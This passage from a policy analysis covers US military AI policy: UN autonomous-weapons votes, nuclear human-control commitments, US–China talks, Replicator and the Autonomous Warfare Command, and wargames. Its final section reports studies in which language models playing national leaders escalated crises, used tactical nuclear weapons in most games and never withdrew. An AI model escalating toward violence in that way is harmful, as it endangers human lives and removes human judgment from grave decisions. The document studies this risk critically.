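The committee also approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025, by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution called for completing the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a view to future negotiations. The full Assembly adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states supported a further resolution, apparently in October 2026, but that total does not show how the United States voted.

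US opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons dates back at least to the Biden administration, which preferred non-binding guidance. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries then proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The November conference in Geneva instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The conference works by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

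The United States still takes part in some international forums on military AI. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research opened a center on AI and security in 2026 with funding from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and China, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

### Human control of nuclear weapons

US commitments on nuclear weapons are separate from the Declaration and more specific. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to critical steps before the decision, which could include assessing whether a missile attack is under way. The United States, Britain and France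 made a similar joint commitment that year, in nearly the same words as the provision later dropped from the Declaration.

President Biden and President Xi Jinping reached a narrower agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover the warning systems that inform that decision. If software misidentified a satellite launch as an attack and a president ordered retaliation as a result, a human would still have made the decision. The leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI generally, but did not extend the pledge of human control to conventional weapons.

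Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law a month later, states a US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include the validation of communications from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use requires positive human action. The section covers orders and their execution more clearly than the warning that comes before them. As a statute, it is harder to undo than a posture review, but a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition with a penalty.

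None of these commitments covers the captain's decision to fire conventional missiles at Chinese ships, even though such a strike could help start a war that later becomes nuclear.

In November 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The text that the Assembly later adopted demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. A government can oppose such a resolution and still keep humans in control, and section 1638 remained US policy. But the vote made it harder for Washington to press other nuclear states for the same assurance. In 2024 a State Department official had urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment.

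### Talks with Beijing

US and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without announcing any agreement. President Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea in October 2025 does not appear to have produced a commitment on military AI. At a White House summit in September 2026, Xi called for keeping AI "under human control" and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders did agree to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could help if it let one side explain an incident before the other responded, but the agreement does not show that it would work fast enough in a naval crisis.

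The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards announced an understanding on military AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest version of his remarks. Bessent said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". "SI" stands for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

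This is the only commitment with Beijing described here that seems to reach conventional force, but its scope is uncertain. The first phrase covers every military decision, while the second covers only major actions. A strike on the Chinese ships would presumably be major, but an automatic salvo of interceptors might not be. A drone that picks its own targets may not count as "SI". No joint text appears to be public, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. For now, Bessent's words are evidence of what Washington thinks the leaders agreed to, and Chinese commanders may have received no new instructions.

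### What voluntary commitments can achieve

Supporters see the Declaration as a way to build habits. Steene and Jenks call it a first step and expect endorsers to improve their practices by sharing lessons. A voluntary code can also gain support faster than a treaty, as the growth from 32 endorsers to 54 in under five months suggests. The benefit of sharing lessons is most plausible among allies. If Japanese and American ships share a warning system, common standards for testing it and training crews would make a false alarm less likely to spread from one fleet to the other.

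Critics objected from the start that the Declaration was too weak. A Stop Killer Robots official called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called it a positive signal but an inadequate response to the risks. The Declaration has no inspections or penalties, and endorsers promise only to release "appropriate information" about how they have implemented it.

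A treaty might not solve this problem, because China could refuse to join and any one state can block a deal in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. The more serious weakness in a crisis over Taiwan is that restraint among allies gives American commanders no assurance about Chinese systems. Beijing also has reason to discount the Declaration, because the United States, which wrote it, has since voted against a UN meeting to exchange views on the subject. Habits of restraint could still reduce accidents on the American side, even without Chinese participation. But to reduce the fear of a first strike, each government would need some evidence of how the other's forces will behave, and neither the Declaration nor the Shenzhen understanding provides a way to get it.

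## Replicator, its successors and crisis stability toward China

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a Pentagon effort to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. In a follow-up speech, covered in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she set the target at "multiple thousands" of attritable systems, in several domains, within 18 to 24 months, which put the deadline in August 2025.

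Hicks later wrote a history of the initiative, *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), with Aaron Sherman, her speechwriter at the time. *Move Fast and Scale* describes how a few officials planned the initiative that summer under the name "The Thing" and kept it quiet so that nobody in the department could delay or dilute it. Senate appropriators had just warned the Pentagon against seeking blanket authority to start programs outside the normal budget cycle. The planners therefore chose drones that the military services were already developing, and paid for them with existing budgets and money that Congress would let them move.

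### What Replicator bought and delivered

Replicator was small by Pentagon standards, at about $1 billion over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists a request to shift $300 million of 2023 money, $200 million appropriated for 2024, and $500 million requested for 2025.

The Pentagon named only some of the systems it chose, including AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a munition that circles before diving on a target; Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones; and Performance Drone Works' C-100. It also confirmed selecting uncrewed surface vessels, and press reports listed Anduril's Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) announced a second group of selections that November, which added more air and maritime systems and the software to make them work together. Seven companies supplied software for autonomy and for command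 and control.

The first deliveries came in May 2024, but the total fell short of the goal. T.S. Allen ran the first phase of Replicator at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies. He said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones" by the time he left in the summer of 2025, and that thousands more were on contract. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon for figures for its article *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025), but the Pentagon gave none.

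In November 2023, Hicks told reporters that the test of success was whether the department fielded thousands of these systems within 18 to 24 months (Defense Writers Group, 2023). The public evidence indicates that the department did not. Hicks and Sherman maintain that the effort was on track when they left office in January 2025, and say they do not know whether it met the goal by August or later.

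Accounts of what went wrong differ. The Defense One opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) blames unfinished designs, high prices, slow manufacturing, and a lack of software to direct large mixed swarms. Hicks and Sherman point to Congress, which passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Both could be true, since late funding slows production and buying immature drones wastes money.

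### From Replicator to a four-star command

In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Replicator's work on attritable drones had moved to a new division of Special Operations Command, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). DAWG's budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the administration requested up to $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much.

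That comparison exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion request covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. The department had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems the year before, so a fairer estimate is a fourfold increase, although the two categories may not match exactly. Only about $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The rest depended on a separate reconciliation bill, which Congress might not pass.

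The quantities have grown as well. The Drone Dominance Program, which buys small one-way attack drones, planned to order 30,000 at $5,000 each from 12 vendors in the first half of 2026. Later rounds would raise the order to 150,000 and cut the price to $2,300, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The first order alone is several times Replicator's whole target. But these drones are small, and the Congressional Research Service questions whether Replicator's systems have the range to matter in the Pacific.

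On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the next step, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer that would combine buying drones with using them in operations. Vincent reported that Hegseth cited Ukraine, where he saw the lesson as the ability to adapt rather than the value of any one drone. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each military service will also set up a component of the command.

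Under a memo of 30 November, the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind. If it does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

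Putting procurement and operations under one commander should shorten the time between a complaint from the field and a software fix. It also brings the people who want a weapon closer to those who decide whether it is ready. Officials outside the command would still conduct the directive's senior review, but only for weapons that are not exempt.

### Fielding fast and deciding fast

Replicator's stated goal was to field systems faster, not to speed up decisions. Hicks linked faster decisions to a different program, the Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control network. In London in December 2024, she said it would give the United States and its allies "a clear decision advantage", according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

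When each drone has its own operator, it can wait for that person's decision. Once the Pentagon buys thousands of drones without training thousands of operators, each operator has to direct many drones through software and has less time for each decision. An operator in charge of forty drones, each finding a possible target every ten minutes, would face four decisions a minute, which leaves fifteen seconds for each with no breaks.

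Jamming would take away even those fifteen seconds, and Chinese forces would have strong reasons to jam. TWZ reported that Hicks wanted Replicator's systems to keep working when bandwidth was "limited, intermittent, degraded, or denied". A drone that has lost its link can break off, continue against the targets its operator already chose, or choose new ones. A time limit or boundary stored on board would still apply, but the operator could not order the drone to stop and so would no longer be supervising it, even if its documentation describes it as supervised.

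*Defense One* argues that Directive 3000.09 cannot cope with thousands of drones because keeping a human in the loop becomes "a mathematical impossibility." People could not supervise that many drones individually, but the directive does not require a human in the loop, and a commander can exercise judgment before launch. For a swarm, the commander would have to predict what hundreds of drones will encounter and how they will react to one another, in waters that may also hold fishing boats and neutral ships. In a letter objecting to Replicator, the advocacy group Public Citizen warned that networks of autonomous systems behave unpredictably.

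Drones that share the same software could also repeat a mistake that a sailor would make once. A thousand of them could take fishing boats for missile boats many times before headquarters receives the first report, and Chinese commanders could easily mistake a burst of identical errors for a planned attack.

Officials have said little about how Replicator complied with the directive. Hicks promised that its systems would follow the department's ethical and responsible approach to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Kathleen Hicks*. Asked whether they were weapons, she replied that such systems and weapons were "not synonymous" because the systems have many other uses. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked whether any autonomous weapon had gone through senior review, the Pentagon declined to comment on the process. Bajak (2023) got no answer either, as reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may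 speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. Officials told him that humans would always be in control, while outside experts expected people to end up in supervisory roles.

This silence does not show that anyone broke the rules. Given the directive's exemptions and exclusions, few of Replicator's systems may have needed senior review. But a software update could move a drone from one class to another without visibly changing the hardware, so outsiders could not tell. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed consistency with the directive and the Political Declaration as an open issue for Congress.

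### Deterrence and stability in Pentagon statements

Hicks justified Replicator as a deterrent. According to VOA, she wanted China's leaders to wake up every day, consider the risks of aggression, and conclude that "today is not the day". Swarms of cheap systems would help a defender stop a larger attacker, and would be hard to plan against or destroy. In terms of the earlier threshold example, they would reduce what the United States stood to lose if China struck first, and so reduce the pressure on the United States to strike first itself.

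That benefit depends partly on what Chinese leaders think the drones are for. Hicks and Sherman explain that the Pentagon publicized Replicator's goal and timetable to deter China but kept most details secret to prevent theft and countermeasures. This secrecy is a drawback in a crisis because Chinese planners who cannot tell whether the drones are meant to sink an invasion fleet or to start a war with a surprise attack on ports and airfields may, out of caution, assume the second.

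Within days of Replicator's launch, Chinese state television broadcast a program about it that included a hologram of Hicks, and a year later the broadcaster ran a half-hour special. Other Chinese commentary called the plan "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". Public mockery is a poor guide to what the Chinese military believes in private, so it is weak evidence that Replicator deterred or alarmed anyone.

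The Pentagon's strategy documents mostly discuss escalation and speed separately. The 2022 National Defense Strategy warned that the risk of inadvertent escalation was especially high in space and cyberspace, where thresholds and norms are unclear. It also named AI and autonomy among the technologies that could change how wars are fought, but gave no rule for slowing decisions to reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation.

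Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo comes closest to stating a trade-off. It told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave entirely as intended. The memo also started projects on swarms and on AI agents for battle management, but it does not weigh a commander's decision time against the chance of provoking China.

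The current National Defense Strategy, published later the same month, takes a milder tone toward Beijing. It aims to deter China through strength, not confrontation, and proposes wider contacts between the two militaries to support strategic stability and de-escalation. It treats those contacts as diplomacy and does not use them to limit autonomous weapons.

None of these documents specifies how much speed a commander should give up for stability, so readers have to infer the balance from the budgets, the deadlines and the January memo, which all favor speed. The Autonomous Warfare Command's Pentagon-approved mission is to build unmanned forces rapidly and deliver "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". The mission statement mentions neither human judgment nor escalation, but it is short, and classified war plans or rules of engagement may be more exact. Still, the Pentagon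 has publicly set dates and dollar figures for fielding drones and nothing comparable for crisis stability.

### Wargames and experiments

Nobody has observed a crisis between two forces that rely heavily on autonomous weapons, so the evidence comes from wargames. These can show how an escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes one of the first games on the subject, run by RAND researchers. It simulated a confrontation in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies, with AI and autonomous systems in widespread use. Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, and the speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation. This combination is troubling because switching a fleet to automatic to show resolve also removes the time in which the other side could back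 down.

The RAND game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a government that puts its own people at risk shows that it means to fight. That counts against Hicks's argument, at least where drones replace crewed ships and aircraft, though Hicks always presented Replicator as a supplement to them. But this was a single exploratory game without a comparison group, and different players might have produced a different result.

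*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) had a stronger design and a more reassuring result. National security professionals worked through the same crises, but the other side shot down a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others. Those who lost a drone tended to retaliate less, because no aircrew had been killed or captured.

If that holds in the Taiwan Strait, sending drones on the most exposed patrols could give both governments a way to avoid escalation after a clash. But the drones in these games were remotely piloted and were the ones attacked. The games did not test what happens when an autonomous drone kills Chinese sailors. Leaders may also take more risks with uncrewed aircraft, so there could be more clashes even if each one is less dangerous.

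The RAND and Lin-Greenberg results are compatible because RAND's concern machines that act quickly and Lin-Greenberg's concern machines that get shot down. Together they suggest that what a drone may do without permission matters more than the number of drones. For example, a thousand unarmed scout drones might calm a crisis that fifty drones with authority to fire would make worse.

Other experiments concern software that advises commanders. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how teams drawn from 214 national security experts and language models simulating those teams responded to a fictional US–China crisis. The humans and models broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. The models were from OpenAI's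 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, which are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The comparison with human experts is still worth copying, because a model's aggressiveness is hard to interpret without a human baseline.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games but rarely launched an all-out nuclear attack. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw. Threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance.

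Those numbers are alarming, but they do not predict what would happen if a real headquarters used such models. Payne built the scenarios around nuclear confrontation, no human teams played them for comparison, and the models faced no real consequences. The developers have since released newer models. No announced US policy would give a language model the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and doing so would run counter to the nuclear commitments described earlier.

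The finding most relevant to the captain's problem is that GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated much more readily when it faced a deadline. A test without a deadline would have missed this. Before a destroyer carries a system that recommends strikes, testers could run the system through the same crisis with a four-minute deadline and a four-hour deadline, and compare its recommendations.
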